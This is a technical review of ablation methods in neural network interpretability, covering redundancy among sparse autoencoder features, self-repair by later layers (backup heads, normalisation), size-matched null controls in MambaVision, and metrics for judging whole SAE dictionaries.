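In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) also removed many features and found little damage to GPT-2's performance on the Mary-and-John completion task. Munigety trained a small SAE of 1,024 features on the layer 9 state at the last position of the prompt, using prompts with 16 different names. For each name, at least one feature fired strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly when it was the wrong one.

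Removing one of the ten most selective features lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its own name was the answer, from about 3.8, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Munigety then removed the features cumulatively:

| Features removed | Mean logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
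| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety takes this as a sign that the network has redundant pathways for the task. It may have them, but the table is weak evidence because the ten most selective features belong to ten different names. On a prompt whose answer is "Mary", removing the features for Tom, Jane and Adam takes away almost nothing the model was using. The cumulative test is therefore close to ten separate single-feature tests on different prompts.

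The size of the drop supports this reading. If ten of the 16 names each lose 0.67 and the others lose nothing, the average loss is 0.67 × 10/16 = 0.42, close to the actual drop of 0.39. The result shows no sign of a positive interaction, and this choice of features would be unlikely to produce one even if every name had several backup copies.

Accuracy was also a poor measure here, since a drop of 0.67 seldom reverses a lead of 3.7. Most of the state was also still intact. An average of 87 features were active on each prompt, and the fifteen selected ones together explained only 31 percent of the state's variance, compared with 99.7 percent for the full SAE. Attention heads in layer 10, after the point of removal, also copy the name to the last position, so the model could still get part of its answer from them.

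The selection method may have missed features that matter more. Among the ten features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56), although ten is a small sample. When Munigety tried names that weren't in the SAE's training data, three other features dominated, and each fired for more than one name. If these general features are also active on the original names, they could supply some of the information that the selected features seemed to carry alone.

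One could distinguish redundancy from a poor choice of features by taking the prompts for a single name, ranking all active features by their effect on those prompts, and removing them in that order. If the logit difference falls steadily by about the sum of the separate effects, many features contribute and none is a backup. A long flat stretch followed by a sharp fall would suggest that the features include redundant copies. The test would still need controls that remove equal energy, because removing enough of any state eventually breaks the model.

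### Removing groups

All the remedies for redundancy remove more features at once, but they differ in how they choose which features to remove together. Cumulative removal requires only an order. Ranking features by their single scores puts backup copies last, because each scores zero when removed alone. Recomputing the scores after each removal helps with two copies, because once A is gone, B's score rises to 1. It fails with three, because after A is gone, removing either remaining copy still leaves the other working, so both still score zero.

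A more effective test is to remove a large group of features whose loss clearly damages performance, then restore them one at a time. If any one of $n$ copies is enough, restoring any one of them brings performance back, so each copy shows its full effect even though removing it alone had none. This tests sufficiency, but the starting state is already badly damaged and may be unlike anything the network normally processes. Another approach goes beyond testing an existing dictionary and trains a decomposition so that the model still works under many different combinations of removals.

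Clustering chooses in advance which features to remove together. Grouping features by decoder direction will find near-duplicates and shards, but would probably miss the "short" feature, whose direction overlapped only slightly with the letter's. Grouping them by how often they fire together finds copies that fire on the same token, but misses features that divide the inputs between them. Features can also be grouped by whether removing or adding them changes the output in similar ways, which Zhang and Wang checked for their pair of shards. This comes closest to what an ablation test measures, but requires many more runs of the model.

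*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested clustering on artificial data, where the right groups are known. The data combined 64 straight and 64 curved features in a 128-dimensional space, with four present in each sample. Single SAE features recovered an average of 36 percent of the variance in a true feature's contribution. Two ways of grouping SAE features by their activations raised this to 60 and 65 percent. When some of the true features tended to occur together, the same methods reached only 41 and 59 percent, because co-occurrence made separate features look like parts of one. An ablation test that used such a merged group would remove two properties at once and attribute the damage to one of them.

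Ablating larger groups of features also increases the risk of false positives, as Naihin and Stambler found with their standard SAE, so each group needs a matched control. If the features in a group fire together, the control features should too, because two edits change a token more when they overlap on it than when they fall on different tokens.

Unlike subtracting a group's features, projecting out the subspace they span works on every token, whether or not the encoder activated the right feature. It also deletes whatever the reconstruction error holds in the same directions, so it suits shards and tiled curves well. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the six-dimensional projection that damaged line-break prediction made it unnecessary to search through ten overlapping features. But removing more directions does more damage to other properties, which is why the unstable features of GPT-2 are so hard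 to test this way. Projection also leaves copies outside the subspace intact, so the refit check is still necessary.

Instead of grouping features after training, one can train a decomposition whose basic unit is already a group. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call this a block-sparse featurizer. It reconstructs the state as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g,$$

where each block $D_g$ contains a few directions, $z_g$ is a short list of coordinates within that block, and $S$ is a small set of active blocks. In two of their three versions, $S$ contains a fixed number of blocks with the longest $z_g$. The sparsity applies to blocks, so the coordinates inside an active block can take any values. A circle or a helix can then occupy one block, and removing the block removes the whole curve. On artificial data made of straight and curved structures, a single block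 recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance of a structure's contribution on average, compared with about 53 percent for a feature of an ordinary SAE.

A single structure can also be split across several blocks. On Jerpelea and Ananthram's data, average recovery was 77 percent, whether or not the true features tended to occur together. Across ten training runs, a structure needed one block, two blocks, or more than eight for good recovery. Every structure fitted into one block in at least one run, so none was inherently too complex for a single block. Changing the number of blocks from 128 to 512 didn't prevent splits, and allowing more active blocks made them worse. The researchers then changed the selection rule so that two blocks with overlapping directions could no longer be active on the same sample, which raised the share of well-recovered curved structures from 77 to 90 percent in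 the harder version of the data.

The two blocks in a split were usually almost perpendicular, each covering different dimensions of the same structure, so a search for similar directions would never pair them. They fired together less often than one might expect but more often than chance, so their activations give some evidence of the link. In the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect on a chosen property. A null result from removing one block is therefore open to the same doubt as a null result from removing one SAE feature.

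## How does the rest of the network compensate for a removal?

Removing every feature that carries a particular piece of information may do little damage, because the later layers compute their outputs from the edited state. Some of them may then add more to the right answer than before, or subtract less from it. Researchers call this self-repair, although it may be just a side effect of how the network works.

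### Direct and total effects

An ordinary ablation test measures the total effect of a removal, which is the change in the output when the later layers run as usual on the edited state. The direct effect is the change when the researcher holds every later layer's output at its value from the clean run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes both definitions from causal inference.

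To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the intact model and stores what each later sublayer adds to the residual stream. In a second run, the researcher deletes the part and replaces each later sublayer's output with the stored one. The final state is the clean final state minus the deleted vector. If the researcher also keeps the last normalisation's divisor at its clean value, each logit changes by exactly what the deleted vector contributed to it.

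Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit}_{\text{total}} - \Delta\text{logit}_{\text{direct}}.$$

In one example, an attention head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the actual change in the logit minus the change expected from losing the head's contribution, so here it is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. It can also be negative, when later layers depend on the head's output and contribute less to the logit without it.

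The direct effect measures only what a part contributes to the output without going through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they affect the output mainly through later layers. For an early feature, the difference between the total and direct effects therefore reflects both compensation by later layers and the loss of input that those layers normally use.

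### From backup heads to normalisation

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 completes the Mary-and-John sentences. Three attention heads, which they called "name movers", copy the right name to the end of the prompt. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads had started to supply the name. They called the eight with the most direct influence "backup name movers". They guessed that these backups arose from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so rewards robustness.

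McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's top answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the drop in the logit.

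Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They found self-repair in many late heads, but it was incomplete on average. It varied by token from almost none to more than the head's whole direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head.

They also found that some of the repair needs no response from any later head or neuron. Like a projection, removing a head's output usually shortens the state, so normalisation enlarges the rest. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and no later layer responds, the right token's logit changes by

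$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{logit}_{\text{direct}}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the removal shortens the state by about 2 percent, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The rescaling affects the logit difference less, because a margin of 4 would gain only 0.08. On the tokens where a head had the largest direct effect, normalisation offset around 30 percent of that effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure more as evidence that the mechanism matters than as a precise estimate.

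### New contributions and released opposition

Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Suppose instead that the later component does nothing when the head is present and adds 0.7 when it is removed. The logit again falls by 0.3. The head's direct effect is 1 and its total effect is 0.3 in both cases, but before the removal, the head and the later component together added 0.3 in the first case and 1 in the second.

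Telling these cases apart requires looking at what the later component does in the clean run. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) did this for the Mary-and-John task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They first identified suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. They then zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name. The rest of the network compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Of this, 0.32 came from the suppression heads subtracting less, 0.51 from changes in the other heads and feed-forward layers, and the remainder from normalisation.

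They also tested what these responses were worth in six sizes of Pythia. They repeated the removal while holding the responding heads at their clean outputs at the answer position, and let everything after them run. These are the results for three of the sizes, in logits:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Damage with all later parts free | Damage with backup heads held | Damage with backup and suppression heads held |
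|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In the smallest model, the margin rose slightly in an ordinary ablation test, which would suggest that the removed heads don't matter. Holding the responding heads fixed revealed nearly the whole loss. In the largest model, the ordinary test showed about two thirds of the loss. At 2.8 billion parameters, the damage with both groups held fixed was twice the direct contribution, so some of the parts not held fixed must have contributed less than before. Holding a few heads fixed therefore doesn't isolate the direct effect, but it shows how much those heads were reducing the damage.

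Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was there all along. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for about half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' values, they moved them in steps towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Let $\lambda$ be 1 at the clean value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the opposite value. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the right verdict then roughly followed a straight line:

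$$E_r(\lambda) = a_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

They tested 81 later components, chosen because they write words related to truth or falsehood. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them and negative for 52, which means those 52 contributed more as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at values in between, with a median error of 9 percent of the component's range.

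This is good evidence against a switch that turns on only once the signal is gone. But a negative slope can occur without opposition in the clean model. With $a_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, a component contributes 0 in the clean run and 1 at the midpoint, as a gradual backup would. Gupta and colleagues' figures don't distinguish opposition from gradual backup either, because their 0.51 is a net change that could include opposition from components they hadn't labelled as suppressors. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked to normalisation. This needn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent, since swapping a value for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the state.

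Neighbouring layers can also oppose each other in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven model families, where the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's contribution turned towards the missing one, especially early in the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next layer's response to a small change was close to −1 times that change in many of the directions where the earlier layer wrote most strongly, so it cancelled almost all of the change, whether an addition or a removal.

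An SAE feature at a single layer may be something the next layer deletes anyway, in which case removing it one layer early would do little harm. Patrawala and colleagues have an untested hypothesis that layers write several candidates and later layers remove the wrong ones. On the last digits of 1,808,202, for instance, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" before the next removes two of them. A researcher who finds that removing a feature is harmless should check whether the feature's direction is still present one layer later in the clean run.

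### Shuffled removals in MambaVision

Another way to look for compensation is to remove together all the parts that might replace one another, and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this on three sizes of an image classifier that combines Mamba blocks with attention blocks, using all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set.

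They removed one block at a time by replacing its output $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$ over 256 images, which adds $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. As a control, they added the same $\Delta$ with its coordinates shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. Each shuffle was the same for every image and position, and they averaged over ten shuffles per block. A second control flipped the signs of randomly chosen coordinates. This keeps the size of every coordinate but leaves about half of them unchanged, so it is the weaker control.

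The content effect is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real removal, in percentage points. It is positive when losing the block's content lowers accuracy more than the shuffled change does. Kousar and Zia also ran the test on Swin-T and DeiT-Small, two classifiers that use only attention, to check that it could detect content.

| Model | Average damage per block | Average content effect | Blocks with a significant content effect | Content effect relative to damage |
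|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision, a shuffled change did almost the same damage as the real removal. For the smallest model, an equivalence test put the average content effect well within a margin of 0.10 points, and the sign-flip null gave a similar result (−0.005). In the control networks, removing a single block did up to 1.0 points more damage than the null in Swin-T and up to 4.2 points more in DeiT-Small. The averages for these networks are small only because the null did more damage in some blocks, and the positive and negative effects cancelled.

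An ablation test could mislead if it has no control matched for the size of the change. Removing the first attention block in one stage of MambaVision-T caused a drop of 1.13 points, more than removing any other block, so an ordinary ablation study would rank it as the most important. But shuffled versions of the same change caused a drop of 1.29 points, so the network seems to be sensitive to any change of that size at that position.

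However, MambaVision's blocks don't necessarily carry unusually little content. Removing any one of them does unusually little damage, and a block whose removal does only 0.1 points of damage can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the typical content effect by the typical damage, with an adjustment for noise. By that measure, MambaVision-T is close to Swin-T.

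Shuffling has a weakness, because it can move large values into coordinates that are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real removal caused a drop of only 1.4. This problem is unlikely to explain the small content effects in MambaVision, because the shuffled and sign-flipped nulls agree there.

The choice of measure also matters. In nearly every block of MambaVision-T, the real and shuffled changes affected the log-probability of the correct class differently. Their effects on that class's rank were almost the same, so they differed mainly in how they affected the model's confidence.

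### Removing several blocks at once

When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, almost seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. But shuffled changes can also do more damage together than separately, so the joint removal also needs a null comparison, one that preserves how the blocks' changes align with each other.

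To see why, suppose two removals each add a vector of length 1 to the residual stream. If the vectors point the same way, their sum has length 2. If they are at right angles, it has length 1.41. In general,

$$\|\Delta_1 + \Delta_2\|^2 = \|\Delta_1\|^2 + \|\Delta_2\|^2 + 2\,\Delta_1 \cdot \Delta_2.$$

Shuffling each vector's coordinates separately keeps the first two terms but usually removes most of the third, because large coordinates no longer line up. With six fully aligned unit vectors, the real change would have length 6 and the separately shuffled one only about 2.4. Shuffling all the vectors in the same way keeps matching coordinates together, so every dot product is unchanged. Kousar and Zia call this the shared or aligned null, and use one shuffle for all the blocks of a stage.

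| Blocks removed from MambaVision-T | Loss, real removal | Loss, separate shuffles | Loss, aligned shuffles | Real loss ÷ sum of single losses | Aligned null ÷ sum of its single losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.9 | 1.27 | 1.80 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.6 | 4.22 | 7.81 | 7.0 | 2.5 |

Across the three model sizes, removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the individual removals added together, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 times for the aligned nulls. Most of the extra damage therefore depends on what the blocks compute. The attention blocks always come later within a stage, so these results can't separate the effect of block type from that of depth, and they don't show that attention matters more than Mamba in this model.

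The aligned null changes the conclusion for pairs of blocks. In the four attention pairs that interacted most strongly, the loss from removing both blocks was 0.49 to 2.16 points larger than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. With separate shuffles, this excess was at most 0.29 points, so it looked as if the blocks in each pair compensated for each other. With aligned shuffles, it was 0.40 to 1.32 points, and only one of the four pairs still had a significantly larger excess than its null.

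Kousar and Zia interpret the group result as compensation between blocks. That may be right, but the result could also arise if each block makes a small, separate contribution. Accuracy changes only when answers flip, and removing one block would rarely flip an answer, while removing six could flip many. A shuffled change wouldn't produce the same pattern, because it doesn't systematically remove evidence for the right class. Repeating the single-block removals with the later blocks held at their clean outputs would help show whether those blocks compensate.

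### Redundancy in the dictionary or in the network?

When removing an SAE feature does no harm, other features in the same dictionary may carry the same information, later layers may get it from somewhere else, or both. Suppose features A and B both encode the name "Mary", and a later head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" if either feature is present. A backup head copies the name from earlier in the prompt and adds 2 to the same logit, but only if the first head has added nothing.

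1. Subtract A. The first head still finds B, so the logit doesn't change, and neither does the output of any later head. This redundancy is in the dictionary.
2. Delete everything that A and B span. The first head now adds nothing and the backup head adds 2, so the logit is still unchanged. This redundancy is in the network.
3. Delete the same span again, but hold the backup head at its clean output, which is zero. The logit falls by 2.

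In the third step, the researcher should hold fixed only the components whose contribution to the right answer rose after the removal. If the researcher also held the first head at its clean output, the head would keep adding 2 even though its input was gone, and the removal would look harmless again. The exception is a feature that writes straight to the output. For such a feature, the researcher can hold every later layer fixed, which measures the direct effect.

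The researcher should choose those components on one set of prompts and test them on another, as Gupta and colleagues did. Otherwise the selection favours components that rose by chance, and holding them down will seem to reveal repair. Holding components that hardly responded is a useful control, because combining a clean output with an edited network is itself unusual. The researcher can also hold the last normalisation's divisor fixed in a separate run.

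| One feature removed | Whole span removed | Whole span removed, responding components held | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little damage | Large damage | About the same damage | The dictionary holds copies, and the network can't replace the content |
| Little damage | Some damage | Much more damage | The network partly replaces the content |
| Little damage | Little damage | Large damage | The network replaces the content almost completely |
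| Little damage | Little damage | Little damage | Later layers don't need the content here, or a copy lies outside the span |

In the second and third cases, the dictionary may also contain copies of the feature. The researcher can test for them by removing the single feature again while holding the responding components fixed. If this does damage, the dictionary contained no sufficient copy. In the last case, a refit check on the edited states can reveal a copy outside the span. Deleting the whole span also requires a control deletion of equal energy.

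Backup components can be hard to find because they may do nothing in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a dormant backup and a useless component can look identical to any method that examines components one at a time in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect of ablating them grows.

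In GPT-2, removing the three name movers lowered a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, but removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. Gong and colleagues' ranking separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the ranking's score fell to 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. The margin fell sharply when they held the heads they had found at their clean outputs. This is the third pattern in the table.

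Most of these experiments remove whole heads, layers or blocks. McGrath and colleagues listed whether features show a Hydra effect as an open question, and it is still unclear how often self-repair explains why removing an SAE feature does no harm.

### Is a replaceable part unnecessary?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a part with a large direct effect is important or irrelevant if the network fully compensates for its loss. The same question arises for a lead singer in a theatre, who sings on a normal night but whom the show doesn't need because an understudy can take over.

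If later layers compensate for the removal of a part, that part is arguably unnecessary, because necessity concerns what the model does without it, and the later layers are part of the model. This view is also the practical one for anyone trying to change a model's behaviour. If an engineer deletes a feature to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, and later layers restore the behaviour, the deletion has failed, however large the feature's direct effect was.

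One objection is that the backup may play no role in the run being explained. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. An explanation that includes only one of them predicts the output perfectly but leaves out half of what the model does. Another objection is that the repair can be an accident of the test. If a removal looks harmless only because it shortened the state vector and normalisation then scaled up what remained, whether the part counts as necessary depends on the method of removal.

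Under the definition in terms of loss, a part that the network immediately replaces is unnecessary at that place. It can still contribute to the output, but the total effect alone doesn't show this. When a backup takes over, the direct effect is the better measure of the part's contribution, because the part supplied that full effect in the clean run. The total effect is better if the removal only stops another component from opposing the part. In the example of the head that adds 1 and the component that subtracts 0.7 in response, the total effect of 0.3 better measures what the head added to the answer.

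## Can ablation show that a whole decomposition is right?

The experiments so far removed features, directions or blocks that researchers had chosen. They don't test a dictionary as a whole, which could contain a few useful features and thousands of arbitrary ones. To test a whole SAE, researchers usually replace the model's original state with the SAE's reconstruction, which removes everything the SAE fails to capture, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

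### Loss recovered

The standard score compares this damage with the damage from destroying the state altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when it runs on the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is its loss when the researcher deletes the whole state at that layer. Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 nats, the loss with the SAE is 3.2, and the loss with the state set to zero is 12.0. The loss recovered is then 8.8/9.0, or 97.8 percent.

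That score looks almost perfect mainly because the baseline is so bad. A model that ignored its input and gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of only 10.8 nats. If the researcher used the average state as the baseline instead, and the loss rose only to 5.0, the same reconstruction would score 90 percent. Some published evaluations use zero as the baseline and others use the average, so their scores aren't comparable, as Shi and colleagues point out.

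A small rise in loss can also mean a much weaker model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the fraction of the original model's training compute at which it first reached the altered model's loss. The paper's small language model has a loss of 2.71 nats. An altered version with a loss of 2.84 nats only matches the original at 27 percent of its training compute, yet it would score 98.6 percent on loss recovered with a baseline of 12 nats. The paper notes that an SAE with 16 million features, inserted at one layer of GPT-4, recovered 10 percent by the stricter measure.

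Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the features are the right ones. GPT-2's states have 768 dimensions, so any 768 perpendicular directions reconstruct every state exactly and recover all of the loss. Reconstruction is harder for an SAE because it can use only a few features at a time, but the score still depends only on the sum of those features.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

In the example, the extra 0.2 nats come from the reconstruction error. The error could be noise, or it could contain something the model needs. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors raise the loss more than random errors of the same length.

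A random error is a weak control, for much the same reason that a random subspace is. An SAE's error could do more damage than a random error of the same size even if the SAE doesn't miss especially important content. Suppose a state has 1,000 dimensions, and the model is equally sensitive to changes in 100 of them and insensitive to changes in the rest. On average, a random error has a tenth of its squared length in the sensitive dimensions. If damage is proportional to squared length, an error of the same size that lies entirely in those dimensions does ten times as much damage. An SAE's error might lie there just because real states vary mostly in those dimensions. A fairer control would use random errors that vary most in the same directions as real states.

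Some of the error can also be a partial ablation of the active features. Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the total strength of these features, which makes them understate those strengths. If an SAE gives each active feature 80 percent of its true strength, the error contains the missing fifth of each one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measured this effect on artificial data by keeping an SAE's choice of active features but recomputing their strengths to minimise the error. For an SAE trained with the penalty, the strengths rose by 22.5 percent on average and the squared error fell by 91 percent. For a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty, the average strength hardly changed.

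Shi and colleagues write that error may also arise because the dictionary lacks rare features or because the state has a dense component that no sum of a few directions captures. In one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, extrapolating a fitted curve suggests that the unexplained variance would level off at 18.6 percent as the dictionary grows.

The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE that used 593 features for the direction with the highest variance in the model's states, although replacing the state's value along that direction had no effect after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used only two features for that direction.

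A more direct test is to keep the error and delete the reconstruction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2. They replaced the outputs of groups of attention heads with their average output plus the SAE's error, and compared the result with using the average alone. If the error contains nothing useful for the task, the two results should match. SAEs trained on prompts for this task did well on this test, and their reconstructions were also nearly sufficient for the task. SAEs trained on general web text did worse on both measures. These tests are more informative than loss recovered alone, but they still test the reconstruction only as a whole.

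### Partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether SAEs need the right features to score well. They first made artificial states from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each state. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active features per state, so the SAEs had the right size and sparsity.

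When some true features were much more common than others, each of the four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features and the other three types only 7 to 9 percent. A feature counted as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When every true feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about two thirds of the variance.

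The recovered features were almost all among the most common ones, which helps explain how the SAEs could miss so many features and still score well. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all activations. Missing rare features therefore only slightly lowers a score averaged over all states, for the same reason that removing a rare feature barely changes the average loss.

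Nobody knows the true features of real model states, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that stayed partly random. They trained each version on 500 million tokens, using states from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the first, they froze the decoder directions at random values. In the second, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. In the third, they froze the encoder directions, which largely determine when each feature fires, at random values.

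They tested causal editing with facts about cities. To make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, they transferred some of the feature values for "Tokyo" to "Paris", using a trained mask to choose which ones. A good edit changes the country but leaves other facts alone, such as the language people speak in Paris. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

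| BatchTopK SAE with 160 active features | Variance explained | Accuracy of predicting a concept from one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The partly random SAEs also did well on interpretability. A language model given a description of a feature predicted when the feature fired with an accuracy of 0.87 for the best partly random version and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, but they don't conclude that SAEs are useless.

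The match on causal editing, 0.73 against 0.72, is less damaging than it sounds. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the country but leave every other fact intact. By that standard, the fully frozen decoder did little. At the other two sites Korznikov and colleagues tested, in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, every version scored close to 0.5, so those results can't distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones.

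The version that matched the trained SAE was also far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction training favours:

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $f$ is a useful direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional state typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues show that a random start has practically no chance of landing within 0.8 of a given feature, but a direction may not need to be that close to be useful. When they required a cosine of at least 0.95 with the start, which still allows 0.31 with $f$, the editing score was 0.681. With the decoder fully frozen from the same kind of start, it was 0.562. Much of the improvement therefore came from small learned changes to the directions.

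### Editing with only two features

Makelov and colleagues found a clearer difference between trained and frozen dictionaries. They first built a supervised dictionary for the Mary-and-John task, using three facts about each prompt: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order in which the two names appear. The feature for "the answer is Mary" is the average head output on prompts where Mary is the answer, minus the average over all prompts. The sum of the overall average and a prompt's three features approximates the head's output on that prompt.

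To change the answer from John to Mary, they subtracted the feature for John and added the one for Mary. They counted the edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same token as when they inserted the real output from a prompt whose answer was Mary. The supervised dictionary shows what a good decomposition can achieve on this task, without assuming that an SAE must find the same features.

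For an SAE, they searched for features to remove from the original output, and features to add from the other prompt, that would bring the original output as close as possible to the other prompt's output. In the main test they allowed only two changes. They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Without that check, an SAE could pass with one feature for every combination of answer, repeated name and word order. Swapping one such feature for another would make the right edit but replace the whole reconstruction, so the SAE wouldn't have separated the answer from the other two facts.

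Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but the newer gated and TopK SAEs came close to it. An SAE with its decoder frozen at its random initialization did significantly worse than the trained SAEs, so the learned directions mattered.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Makelov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, and in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, the fully frozen decoder also did worse than the trained one. The near-tie came from a less strictly frozen decoder, which Makelov and colleagues didn't test.

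The remaining difference may come from the number of features each edit can use. A trained mask can combine many imperfect features, and their unwanted parts may partly cancel. With only two features, such cancellation is unreliable, so each one has to be close to the right direction. The studies also used different models, tasks and training data, and no experiment has varied only the number of edited features. If this explanation is right, an edit with two features is a better test of the individual features than an edit with many, which mainly tests the region they span.

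### A matching direction that never fires

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* also measured how often an SAE entry with the right direction fails to fire on the right inputs, using a small network that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. The network represented only 22 of the features. The audit matched each of these to the SAE entry with the closest direction, presented the feature alone and ablated the entry. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 entries never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them changed nothing. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 were causally inert in this way.

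The paper's abstract describes the 17 features as having passed a standard test of recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90. But the detailed results identify only one that did, at 0.92. By this test, SAEs with the degraded settings recovered an average of 11 percent of the 22 features, or two or three. Most of the 17 were probably poor matches from the start, so it isn't surprising that removing them had no effect.

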